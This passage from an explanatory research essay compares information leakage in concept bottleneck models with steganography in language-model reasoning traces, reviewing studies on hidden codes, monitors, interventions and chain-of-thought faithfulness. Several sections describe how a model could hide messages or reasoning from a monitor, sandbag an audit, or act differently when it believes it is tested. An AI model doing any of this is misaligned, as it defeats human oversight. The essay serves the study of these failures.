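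Most leakage would be public in this sense, since anyone with enough labelled examples can learn to decode it. It is hidden only from people who rely on the concept names, but the names are the reason for having a concept layer, so the appropriate Sentinel for a CBM is a reader who uses them. For traces, Anwar and colleagues similarly suggest fixing the Sentinel as a human or a model with human-level comprehension if the aim is human oversight.

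With that choice, the definition covers both leakage and steganography, partly because it doesn't depend on how the information got there. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a positive gap can't distinguish deliberate hiding from a less capable Sentinel. Leakage and steganography are the same failure for someone measuring how much a human reader misses, but their differences matter more to someone trying to prevent or detect that failure.

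### Where the two come apart

Leakage and steganography differ in whether the model could have stated the information openly. If a CBM's concept list omits something useful, that information can get through only as leakage, whereas a language model can usually write it down. A commenter on *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* raises this objection, asking why training would favour hiding a relevant fact the model has learned over stating it.

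The post's own account doesn't require an intention to deceive. At first, a model's incidental wording varies at random. Some variations happen to coincide with correct answers, and training on the successful traces reinforces them. A penalty for departing from the original model then steers the changes towards places where they incur little penalty. In the post's main example, the model sees a useful hint at the first step and loses access to it afterwards, so carrying the hint forward is useful. That could produce something very like leakage, although the post proposes the mechanism without testing it. The account doesn't fully answer the commenter, since the model could carry the hint forward openly unless something discouraged that.

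A capable language model might also hide information deliberately because it predicts that a monitor would object to it. A bird classifier has no representation of a monitor, so it can't do this.

Leakage is closest to steganographic messaging, because an ordinary CBM outputs all its scores at once and can't read them back to continue a calculation. It has no equivalent of steganographic reasoning, in which a model uses the hidden content to compute. Current models are much worse at steganographic reasoning than at messaging, but it is the more serious possibility because it would let a long chain of reasoning proceed hidden inside readable text.

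A concept layer can have room to hide information beyond what its task requires. Identifying one of 200 equally common bird species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, but a layer of 112 yes-or-no concepts can hold up to 112 bits. With soft scores stored as 32-bit numbers, the limit is 3,584 bits, although noise would make much of that unusable.

Requiring the yes-or-no concepts to be accurate leaves few of the 112 bits free to carry other information, but a few errors are enough to encode a species name. In a group of 15 concepts, leaving them all alone or flipping exactly one gives 16 options, which is 4 bits. An error-correcting code (the Hamming code) lets a decoder recover those 4 bits without knowing the original answers. Two such groups hold 8 bits, enough to name any of the 200 species with at most two wrong concepts out of 112. That error rate is below 2%, while the bird models that Koh and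 colleagues trained got about 3% of their concepts wrong. A concept layer can therefore be discrete and 98% accurate and still encode the species, although a linear label predictor couldn't decode this scheme and ordinary training probably wouldn't find it.

In a 500-token trace where one token in every ten is a free choice between two equally good words, the 50 choices can hold 50 bits, enough to name six species. At the same rate, an agent that wrote 50,000 tokens could hide 5,000 bits. Using discrete symbols therefore limits hidden content but doesn't exclude it. A trace's limit grows with its length, unlike the concept layer's, which is fixed by the model's design.

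Leakage isn't disguised from anyone who looks for it. A researcher can train a small network to predict a missing concept from the scores, as Mahinpei and colleagues did, and this test doesn't change how the CBM encodes the concept. A steganographic message has to stay hidden even from a reader who suspects it is there. Some codes can be broken, such as the coin-flip words that a Sentinel deciphered when it had more time to think, but others could be impossible to break without a key. Penalising a model in training whenever a monitor finds a hidden message may also teach the model a code that the monitor can't detect.

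**Whether testing changes the behaviour.** A trained CBM gives the same photograph the same scores in an audit as in ordinary use (apart from any noise added by design), so a leakage measurement should hold for similar photographs. A language model might recognise the audit and behave differently. Anwar and colleagues note that a Receiver could deliberately do badly on the auditor's task to make the gap look small. They think this would be difficult, because the Receiver would have to match the performance of a Sentinel whose identity the auditor can keep secret.

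They also prove that the gap can be zero even when the trace contains a working code, if the audit leaves out part of the situation. Suppose a trace secretly records whether the correct answer, yes or no, matches a random bit that the model sees only in real use. During the audit, even a Receiver that decodes the record learns nothing about the answer, so the gap is zero. Once the bit is available, the same record reveals the answer. The concept scores that are informative only in combination have the same structure. The problem is more worrying for language models because the missing piece could be as subtle as whether the model believes it is being tested.

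### Separately trained bird classifiers

Cunningham studied hidden information in autoencoders to find a way to prevent it. He hoped that networks trained separately on the same task would all use the readable part of the code in the same way but hide the extra information differently. A new encoder that had to work with all of their decoders would then be able to use only the readable part. This worked with the binary strings. With eight separately trained decoders, the new encoder quickly learned to communicate the first half of the string but mostly failed to communicate the second. One possible failure listed in the agenda was that separate networks might hide the extra information in the same way.

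In April 2023, Cunningham published a follow-up on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that tested this on CBMs. He used the CUB bird photographs with 109 attributes but left out the usual majority vote within each species. A model therefore couldn't simply recognise the species and look up its attributes, which made the task much harder. These are the approximate shares of birds that the models identified correctly:

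| Concepts given to the label predictor | Joint model | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own predictions | 70% | 40% |
| The annotators' labels | 15% | 30% |

The joint model is far more accurate with its own concept values and less accurate with the human labels. You'd expect this if its concept values carried extra information and its label predictor relied on it. The sequential model also loses accuracy with the human labels, because they are noisy and differ from the concept values its label predictor was trained on.

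He then took two joint models and gave the concept values from one to the label predictor of the other. The swap barely affected accuracy, which should have fallen towards the sequential model's level if each model had learned its own code. The two models were learning to encode the extra information in the same way and at the same speed. When one model had dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the swapped accuracy fell clearly but stayed far above the sequential model's. When the models put different weights on concept errors, swapped accuracy was lower the further apart those weights were.

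More surprisingly, the sequential model's label predictor did better with a joint model's concept values than with the sequential model's own, even though it had never been trained on the joint model's values. Joint training had changed when concepts switched on, and much of the extra information this added must have been in a form the label predictor could already use. This limits another possible defence, freezing the label predictor while retraining the concept predictor.

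Training a label predictor on a mixture of concept values from two models didn't remove the extra information either. One reason may be that it could tell where the values came from. A small classifier given a single set of concept values identified which of two models had written it with the following accuracy, where chance is 50%:

| Weight on concept errors in the two models | With dropout | Without dropout |
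|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 2.0 | 97.9% | 86.0% |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 98.1% | 82.3% |

Two models trained with the same settings therefore wrote concept values that another model could use but that the classifier could still tell apart. Cunningham found this encouraging for detection, because it suggests that hiding information noticeably changes the values. The evidence is indirect, since the classifier was telling one leaking model from another, while an auditor would need to tell a leaking model from a clean one.

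The extra information seemed to go mainly into low-entropy concepts, those that are almost always absent or present. The lower a concept's entropy, the more the joint models' predictions for it tended to differ from the sequential model's. This correlation was consistent in direction but varied in strength, and the size of a change doesn't show how much information it carries.

A likely reason is that changing these scores adds little to the training penalty. Suppose a model raises the probability of a rare attribute from 0.2% to 2%. The model still correctly predicts "no" and the penalty is tiny, but the raw score has moved by 2.3. The same movement in an uncertain concept could take it from 24% to 76%, which would add a large penalty whenever it went the wrong way.

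In the discussion below *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, the post's author argues that hidden information should go where the model is already uncertain what to write. If the original model is equally likely to write "big" or "large", letting a hidden bit decide the word adds one bit to the usual penalty for departing from that model. If it would write "big" 99% of the time, the average penalty is about 3.3 bits. A concept score can vary while remaining a confident "no", but a model that is confident of a word can only hide information there by sometimes writing a different one. The places where the bird classifiers tend to hide information are therefore a poor guide to where a language model would hide it.

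The bird results are only weak evidence that separate fine-tuned language models might converge on the same codes if they developed steganography. The results come from one informal study of one dataset, published as work in progress, and the similarity depended on shared pretraining. All of the main models started from the same image network, and two models trained from scratch didn't share their extra information in the same way. Those two models were also much less accurate, so the comparison doesn't show that pretraining was the only cause.

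Shared pretraining is common among language models, though, since developers often fine-tune several models from the same base. Anwar and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained GPT-4.1 to write enciphered reasoning about a secret input that triggers a backdoor in a program. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 recovered more of these secrets than Sentinels based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them decode the cipher, though stricter safeguards in GPT-5 could also explain the difference.

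If codes do converge, having one fine-tuned copy read another's trace won't reliably prevent hidden communication. Cunningham had proposed a safeguard of this kind in the discussion of the 2022 post, with separately trained models that must respond to each other's thoughts. A related copy could make a better monitor, because it might use information that a person would miss. But it would be a misleading Sentinel, because it could use the hidden content as well as the Receiver and produce a gap of zero even if a human reading the same trace couldn't tell what it contained.

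## Whether concept names and reasoning steps mean what they say

Leakage and steganography add information that a reader misses, but a concept value can have the wrong name without carrying any extra information. Suppose a CBM outputs "no" for black wings exactly when the wings are black, and "yes" otherwise. A reader who trusts the name would be wrong every time. Yet the value holds all the information about its concept and nothing else, so it is sufficient and minimal. Its leakage scores are zero because mutual information depends on which cases a value separates, not on what those cases are called.

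Anyone with annotated pictures would detect the problem with this model immediately, because its accuracy on that concept would be 0%. The problem is harder to detect when a concept value usually matches its label but depends on something else in the picture.

### Where a bird model looks

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, studied CBMs on the same knee x-rays and bird photographs as Koh and colleagues. For the birds, they drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a given output. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird instead of just the wing, in both the jointly trained model and the independently trained one. The maps for leg colour missed the leg with all three methods used to compute them.

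Both models had predicted the mapped concepts correctly, at least on these training pictures. This doesn't show that they detected the concepts themselves, because accuracy only measures how often a value matches its label. A model can predict "striped wings" correctly from bill shape and breast colour if those reliably go with striped wings.

The knee experiments show a different problem, leakage. When Margeloiu and colleagues left only one of the ten concepts in the layer, the joint model's error on the severity grade was between 0.44 and 0.50. A model given that concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, so the joint model's concept value must have carried extra information about the grade. The independent model showed no such advantage, with an error between 0.58 and 0.79. On the birds, however, the independent model's saliency maps were as misplaced as the joint model's.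 Training that removes the incentive to leak evidently doesn't ensure that a concept depends on the part of the picture it names.

The saliency maps alone are fairly weak evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models, and a model might legitimately use a bird's whole outline to locate its wing.

### Recognising the species first

The bird labels may explain the maps, although the saliency study didn't test this. Because of the majority vote, every picture of a species has the same 112 concept labels, so the surest way to predict them is to recognise the species and recall its usual attributes.

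If a crow had unusual white wings, a concept predictor that looked at the wings would output "no" for "black wings", and training would count this as an error. A predictor that recognised the crow from its bill and body shape, then output the usual attributes of crows, would be scored as fully correct.

Independent training doesn't prevent this. The concept predictor never receives a species label, but the 112 attributes together identify the species 99% of the time, so they amount to one. Cunningham's results without the majority vote fit this explanation. His sequential model identified about 40% of the birds, compared with 76% for Koh and colleagues' version. But annotations of individual pictures are noisier, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

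A model of this kind recognises the species from the picture, infers the attributes from the species, and then predicts the species from those attributes. Someone reading the concept layer would conclude that the model identified a crow by its black wings, when it output "black wings" because it had already recognised a crow. A language model does something similar when it reaches an answer and then generates a rationale for it. The CBM would still pass the causal test because its label depends on its concept values, whereas a rationale generated afterwards may have no effect on the answer.

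Concept values are less useful to a monitor looking for errors if the model derives them from the species it has predicted. Suppose it mistakes a raven for a crow. If it had judged the bill, tail and wings separately, some of those values would probably fit a crow badly, and a reader might notice the conflict. If it derived all 112 values from the mistaken species, they would fit a crow perfectly and give the reader no independent evidence about whether the prediction was right.

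The knee data don't have this problem in the same form. Radiologists scored each x-ray separately, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings. But the published saliency maps cover only birds, so they can't show whether a model trained on these labels uses the right part of the joint.

### Right sums from wrong digits

Concept names can be completely wrong when nobody labels the concepts. In neuro-symbolic predictors, a neural network predicts the concepts and a rule written by people computes the final label from them. Designers usually train these systems on the final labels alone and expect the rule to force the network to learn the intended concepts. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study what they call reasoning shortcuts, where the network learns wrong concepts that still give the right labels.

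*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that reads handwritten digits and a rule that adds them. The network is trained on only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, with labels for the sums but not for the individual digits.

| Handwritten digit | Intended reading | Shortcut reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
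| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

With the shortcut, the network reads the first example as 3 + 6 and the second as 1 + 4, getting both sums right but all four digits wrong.

The 2023 paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, you can count such solutions by counting the readings that give the right label on every training example. Here, two digits can make 9 in ten ways and 5 in six ways, so 60 readings fit the data, and only one is intended. A third example, 2 + 2 = 4, fixes the readings of 2 and 3 and leaves ten readings overall. Adding 4 + 2 = 6 leaves only the intended one.

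More data won't always solve the problem. Suppose the label is whether an odd number of three switches are on. A network that mistakes on for off and off for on in the first two switches will still get every label right, so no collection of examples can reveal the error. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind in the rules.

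Shortcuts were the usual outcome in experiments by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues. They trained three types of predictor on every possible pair of digits and kept the models that added almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these, depending on the type, had learned a shortcut. None did when the researchers made the network process each digit separately, which stops it from confusing one digit with the other. But this did not prevent shortcuts when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. One type of predictor, which works out the sum from its own predicted digits, then had an F1 score of 98.1 out of 100 on the sums and 0.3 on the digits. Requiring models to predict both the sum and the product from the same digits was more effective. In a separate test, models trained this way scored above 98 on the digits.

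Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If it mistakes pedestrians for red lights, it will still stop whenever it should, but its concept layer will show a monitor a red light when there is only a pedestrian. The error is harmless until someone reuses the concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance could then fail to stop for pedestrians.

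The researchers also tested models on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. A model trained without concept labels scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, so a developer who compared only action scores would have chosen the model with the worse concept score.

An ordinary CBM is much better protected because it has concept labels for every training example. Without them, it would be less protected than these systems, because it learns the rule as well as the concepts and so its errors can cancel out in more ways. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues add that even accurate concepts don't guarantee the model has learned the right rule.

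They also describe a warning sign that doesn't require concept labels. A developer can train five to ten concept predictors that all solve the task but are encouraged to use different concepts. If some of them classify a figure in the road as a pedestrian and others as a red light, the task doesn't determine what those two concepts mean. A single predictor wouldn't reveal this, because these models tend to assign very high confidence even to concepts they get wrong.

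### Names from a language model

Many recent CBMs replace human annotators with a language model that proposes the concepts and a vision-language model that scores how well each picture matches each concept's name. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested such models with concepts unrelated to the pictures. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the models were still more than 85% accurate when their concepts were terms from Roman law or random strings such as "yeoxs".

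The explanation is simple algebra. Many of these CBMs take the features f(x) from an image network, multiply them by one matrix to get the concept values, and multiply those by a second matrix to get the class scores. Two such steps in a row are equivalent to one:

W₂W₁f(x) = Wf(x).

If there are enough concepts, training can choose the second matrix to compensate for the first, so the choice of names hardly affects the predictions. Tapli and colleagues describe this as bypassing the concepts, but the information still passes through the concept values, so the model still has a bottleneck.

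They solve this by adding a non-linear step before the concept layer, so that the two matrices can no longer be combined into one. Accuracy with random strings then fell by about 25 percentage points, which they take as evidence that predictions now depend on the concepts. That conclusion seems too strong. Similar models with sensible concepts scored between 82% and 86%, so accuracy with random strings must still have been around 60%, whereas guessing would give 1%.

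Another of their measurements raises doubts about the sensible names too. For each picture, they took the 100 highest-scoring concepts and calculated how evenly the scores were spread. The measure is about 4.6 when all 100 scores are equal and lower when a few stand out. On ImageNet100, it was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for Roman law. On the bird photographs, it was 4.31 for the human-written bird attributes and 4.49 for Roman law, so the vision-language model's scores were only slightly less even for attributes such as wing colour than for legal terms. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues also cite 2025 studies by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues, which found that such models can fail to identify some basic visual concepts.

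This makes the reported accuracy of machine-labelled concepts hard to interpret. If a vision-language model supplies the labels for "black wings", a CBM that predicts those labels perfectly has only learned to copy that model, including its mistakes.

### Reasoning about the wrong maze

A sentence in a reasoning trace can also play a different role in the computation from the one it describes. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry results from one pass of the network to the next, from reasoning text, which is what those tokens mean to someone reading them as English. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), removing the words around the intermediate results and keeping only numbers and symbols had little effect on performance. On multiplication problems, the model did even better when a single special token replaced each number,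 although a reader could no longer see what the number was.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models on traces unrelated to the problem, which was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores whichever cell looks most promising. Each trace lists the cells that A* considered, with their costs, and is followed by the correct path. One model was trained on 500,000 mazes with their own traces. Another was trained on the same mazes and paths, but with each maze's trace replaced by one from another maze.

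These models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they started from random weights. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 mazes with traces in structured English. The table gives the percentage of mazes for which each model found a valid path.

| Model | Test mazes | Trained without traces | Correct traces | Other mazes' traces |
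|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained on loop-free mazes | Same type | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small, trained on loop-free mazes | Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Small, trained on random walls | Same type | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Small, trained on random walls | Open caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on loop-free mazes | Same type | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on loop-free mazes | Long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
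| Qwen3-8B, trained on loop-free mazes | Open caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

The small models trained on traces from other mazes never wrote a valid trace. They would begin the search in the wrong place or try to explore a wall, then give a correct path through the actual maze. They did at least as well as the models trained on correct traces in most tests, and far better than the model trained without traces.

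Since the traces were random with respect to the maze, training did not push the models to put information about the maze into them. The tokens may have helped as rows of dots do. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that consistency matters more than correctness. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew.

Even the models trained on correct traces could solve a maze without producing a valid trace. On random-wall mazes, 19% of the correct paths came after a trace that broke the rules of A*. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 89% of these mazes, up from 56%, but the share of correct paths that came after an invalid trace also rose, to 57%.

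The researchers suggest that their findings can extend to pretrained models, but the Qwen3-8B results only partly support this. Training Qwen3-8B on traces from other mazes gave no real advantage over training without traces, and made it much worse on open caves. Correct traces improved its accuracy on long corridors by 21 points, so the content of the trace mattered there.

There are other reasons to be careful about using the small models as stand-ins. Their tokens had no meaning outside the mazes, whereas a large language model has already learned English from text before it is trained to reason. Reasoning models also usually learn from traces they generated for the problem being solved, rather than traces borrowed from another problem. The maze experiments show that a trace can be useful without being about the right problem, but not how often this happens in a frontier model. Valmeekam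 and colleagues likewise claim only that these tokens need not have a meaning people can interpret, although they may have one.

### Traces that are hard to read

Concealment is only one possible explanation for traces like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mix of English and Chinese, or the oddly worded o3 trace that Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues reproduced in 2026. If correct answers depend mainly on the intermediate results in a trace, rewarding those answers does little to keep the surrounding sentences readable.

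The odd words are hard to interpret for the same reason. One of them might store a result that the model uses later, or it might have no function and appear only because training happened to reinforce it. Legibility can't settle this, since the special tokens in the multiplication experiment were useful even though people couldn't read them, and the swapped maze traces were readable but described the wrong maze. An illegible trace at least alerts the reader to a problem, whereas a swapped trace looks normal until someone compares it with the maze.

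### What there is to check against

Valmeekam and colleagues could make that comparison because A* has exact rules, so a program can check every step. They point out that mathematical reasoning in natural language has no such established standard, so researchers have to rely on their own judgement or another language model to find errors.

Even valid reasoning steps may have had no effect on the answer, just as a correct "black wings" prediction doesn't show that the model used the wings in the image. Annotators can make the concept test harder, without knowing anything about the network, by labelling individual photographs, including some of crows with white wings, where inferring wing colour from the species gives the wrong answer. Nobody can build such a test for whether a trace describes how the model reached its answer, because no dataset records the model's true reasoning and annotators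 can't work it out from the question.

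## Editing the intermediate step to test it

Even without a record of a model's true reasoning, an experimenter can edit its chain of thought and see what happens to the answer. Researchers do the same with concept layers, which are also designed to let users edit them.

### Correcting a concept

The knee model's concept values use the same scale as the radiologists' scores, so a user can replace a predicted value with the true one and run the label predictor again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the true scores in an order fixed in advance. Correcting two of the ten values cut the error on the severity grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

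Most of the bird models pass on logits, which have no obvious value for "yes" because a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's scores over the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". They corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour set "black wings", "red wings" and the rest, and they skipped any attribute that wasn't visible in the photograph. Accuracy rose substantially, though it took several groups of corrections, partly because they chose the groups at random. Zabounidis and colleagues' strict bird CBM went from 75% to 99% accuracy when given every true concept, but the full set of majority-vote attributes nearly identifies the species by itself.

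The gains also depended on how the model was trained. With all ten knee findings corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because its label predictor had learned from true concepts. A joint knee model that put too little weight on concept errors got slightly worse when it received the true concept values. For reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain, corrections helped less when the label predictor was replaced with a linear one, even though the model was about as accurate before any correction. A designer therefore can't infer from label and concept accuracy alone how well corrections will work.

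The percentile rule can fail for rare attributes. If only 3% of the training pictures showed red wings, the 95th percentile would probably be the score of a bird without them, so setting "red wings" to "yes" would hardly raise the score. The bird data narrowly avoid this because every listed attribute is present in at least ten of the 200 species, or 5%. Almudévar and colleagues object more generally that the right score for "yes" depends on how scores are distributed among birds that have the attribute, which an ordinary CBM doesn't model. Their Minimal CBM does model this distribution, because training pulls each value towards +3 or −3. Edits use the same two numbers.

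They also point out that changing a concept value can change any other information it carries. For example, in the invented code where the scores for u and v also carried the sign of w, the label was "yes" when the scores added up to more than 1. Suppose u is positive and the other two are negative. The scores are 0.7 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8, so the model correctly answers "no". If a user then sets the score for u to 1 to confirm that it is positive, the total becomes 1.1 and the answer changes to "yes", even though the model was already right about u.

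In tests on photographs of objects, birds and animals, Almudévar and colleagues found that an ordinary CBM's error could rise as a user corrected more concepts. On the animal photographs, where all the models leaked little information, all the methods responded to corrections about equally well.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can spoil corrections, but thinks that whether it does depends on where the extra information is stored. In a hybrid CBM, which adds unnamed units beside the concept scores, a user can overwrite the score for black wings without changing the unnamed units.

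He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Write C for the true concepts, Ĉ for the predicted ones, R for the unnamed units, X for the picture and Y for the label. Sufficiency requires

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

so the unnamed units must hold everything in the picture that bears on the label and that the concepts leave out. (Almudévar and colleagues use "sufficient" differently, for a single value that holds all the information about its own concept.) With the CIFAR-100 superclasses as concepts, the unnamed units would have to supply the missing 2.3 bits.

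Localisation requires, for each concept i,

I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where −i means all the other concepts. What the black-wings score adds to the rest of the layer should match what the true fact adds to the other true concepts. If the unnamed units also recorded wing colour, the score would add nothing and correcting it might have no effect. That is probably what happened in Zabounidis and colleagues' residual models, which were almost as accurate with another picture's concepts.

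To encourage both sufficiency and localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga trains on the full-intervention loss, the label error that remains after replacing every predicted concept with its true value and leaving the unnamed units unchanged. Under certain assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. He has only a hypothesis for why it should also produce localisation, which is that if training regularly supplies the true wing colour in one place, storing it again elsewhere is unnecessary, and networks tend to learn the simpler of two solutions.

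In one experiment, a network was never rewarded for predicting concepts, but its full-intervention loss was computed with the true values of 22 bird concepts written into 22 of its units. Those units came to track the concepts anyway, with an average AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance.

He also used this loss to train the hybrid with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the strict CBM, and its largest weights were on nearly the same concepts. Its concept predictions were almost as good, with an AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.939. Its accuracy rose as he corrected more concepts, and it ended up more accurate than the strict model with all 22 correct. Large hybrids trained without the full-intervention loss gained little or nothing from corrections.

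He leaves one group of objections mostly unanswered. His own earlier work found that leakage can severely weaken corrections when new pictures differ from the training data. He thinks all neural networks share the related problem of learning spurious patterns. That may be so, but it doesn't help a monitor who has to rely on corrections in unfamiliar cases.

### A true correction that makes the answer worse

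In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, proved that the two conditions don't make corrections safe. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the authors, so the paper is partly a revision of his own position. They define intervention harm as

harm = (average label error after the correction) − (average label error before it),

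with the unnamed units held fixed. The proof uses one named concept and one factor missing from the list, and it works with ordinary numbers.

Suppose a severity score gives 1 point for a bone spur and 10 points for a fracture. Each is present in half of all patients, independently of the other, and only the bone spur is on the concept list. The network's single unnamed unit stores whether its bone-spur prediction and the fracture differ. The label predictor recovers the fracture by comparing the two:

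score = c + 10 × (c ⊕ z),

where c is the bone-spur value, z is the unnamed unit, and ⊕ gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

Suppose a patient has a bone spur but no fracture, and the true score is 1. The network misses the bone spur, and a radiologist corrects the error.

| | Bone spur, c | Unnamed unit, z | Fracture as decoded, c ⊕ z | Score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
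| Before the correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 100 |

The radiologist corrected a real mistake, and the correction caused the model to predict a fracture. If the network gets the bone spur wrong in 1% of patients, correcting it every time raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Yet localisation holds exactly, and the unnamed unit is only 0.08 bits short of sufficiency. Giving the fracture more points increases the harm but changes neither localisation nor the shortfall. Even if the network's mistakes become rare enough to bring the shortfall arbitrarily close to zero, giving the fracture enough points keeps the harm high.

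This is a serious problem for the two conditions but less of one for the training method. The full-intervention loss would strongly favor storing the fracture itself in the unnamed unit, because the score would then be perfect after every correction. Espinosa Zarlenga said in his original paper that the conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, since the result also depends on the label predictor. The theorem further shows that there is no limit to the harm, even when the label predictor is about as good as possible on uncorrected cases.

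### Correcting only some of the concepts

The paper's other objection is to the training method. The full-intervention loss measures only what happens after someone has corrected every concept, but a user facing hundreds of concepts will correct just a few.

Suppose a CBM uses two named concepts, "black wings" and "black tail", to predict whether a bird's wings and tail match. Given an overexposed photograph of an all-black bird, it predicts "no" for both concepts. The two errors cancel, so it gives the right label. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to whichever label its concepts imply. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right label.

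| Corrected so far | Black wings | Black tail | Probability of the right label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Wings | yes | no | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Both | yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.11 |

Correcting only the wings makes the prediction much worse. The full-intervention loss is still only 0.11 because it measures only the last row.

The monotonic objective of Verghese and colleagues looks at each step. For a set of concepts already corrected and one more to correct, the penalty is

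max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it).

In the example, the penalty is 2.20 for correcting the wings and zero for correcting the tail. With 50 concepts, there are far too many possible steps to check them all, so each training batch uses a small random sample. The penalty changes only the label predictor and the unnamed units, because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making its concept predictions less accurate.

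In the wings-and-tail example, though, the label predictor applies exactly the right rule. The first correction does harm because the model's errors had happened to cancel out, and a model that avoided the penalty would have to rely on the rule less. Using concepts properly therefore means that some partial corrections will do harm. Verghese and colleagues make the related point that correcting one concept but not another can give the label predictor a combination that was absent from its training data, even when the concept list is complete.

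The monotonic objective was tested on the bird photographs with hybrid models that had 32 unnamed units alongside the named concepts. The tests used 80 lists of 50 attributes, labelled picture by picture, and followed 512 random orders of correction for each model. With neither full-intervention training nor the monotonic objective, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average label loss by 0.0198. With full-intervention training alone, correcting them all reduced the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through a state that was worse than no correction. Adding the monotonic objective reduced that share to 51.4%, and species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. On artificial data, harmful orders became more common as the label depended more on concepts missing from the list.

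The 91.2% is less serious than it sounds, because it includes any increase in loss above a hundred-millionth. After full-intervention training, the largest increase along the way averaged only 0.0054, which lowers the probability of the right species by about half a percent of its value. But the loss is averaged over all the test photographs, so it may have risen much more for some of them.

The improvement from correcting all 50 concepts is even smaller, which suggests that these models made little use of the named concepts. A model that ignored its concepts entirely would show no harm of either kind, so anyone who reports low harm should also report how much corrections help.

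### Cutting a trace short and planting mistakes

The early experiments with language models tested whether the trace affected the answer at all. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged four sentences.

One test is to cut each chain of thought after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and have the model answer each time. If the model gives the same answer with one sentence as with five, the other four probably didn't affect the answer.

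In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the chain of thought to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find what share of the whole population owns at least four. The correct trace multiplies the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

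They summarised each test with a score that is zero if the answer never changes and rises the more often it does. These are six of the eight tasks:

| Task | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
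| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On the easiest science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, which is unsurprising because the model gets 96% of them right without writing anything. However, a model can depend on the trace without benefiting from it. Answers depended on the trace more on LogiQA than on any other task except AQuA, but the trace raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point. On HellaSwag, it made the model less accurate.

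Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their traces on most of the tasks. Their percentages come from a 2023 model with no special training in reasoning, so they provide little evidence about current systems. Their methods have remained more useful, and later work has mostly tried to fix the flaws in them.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

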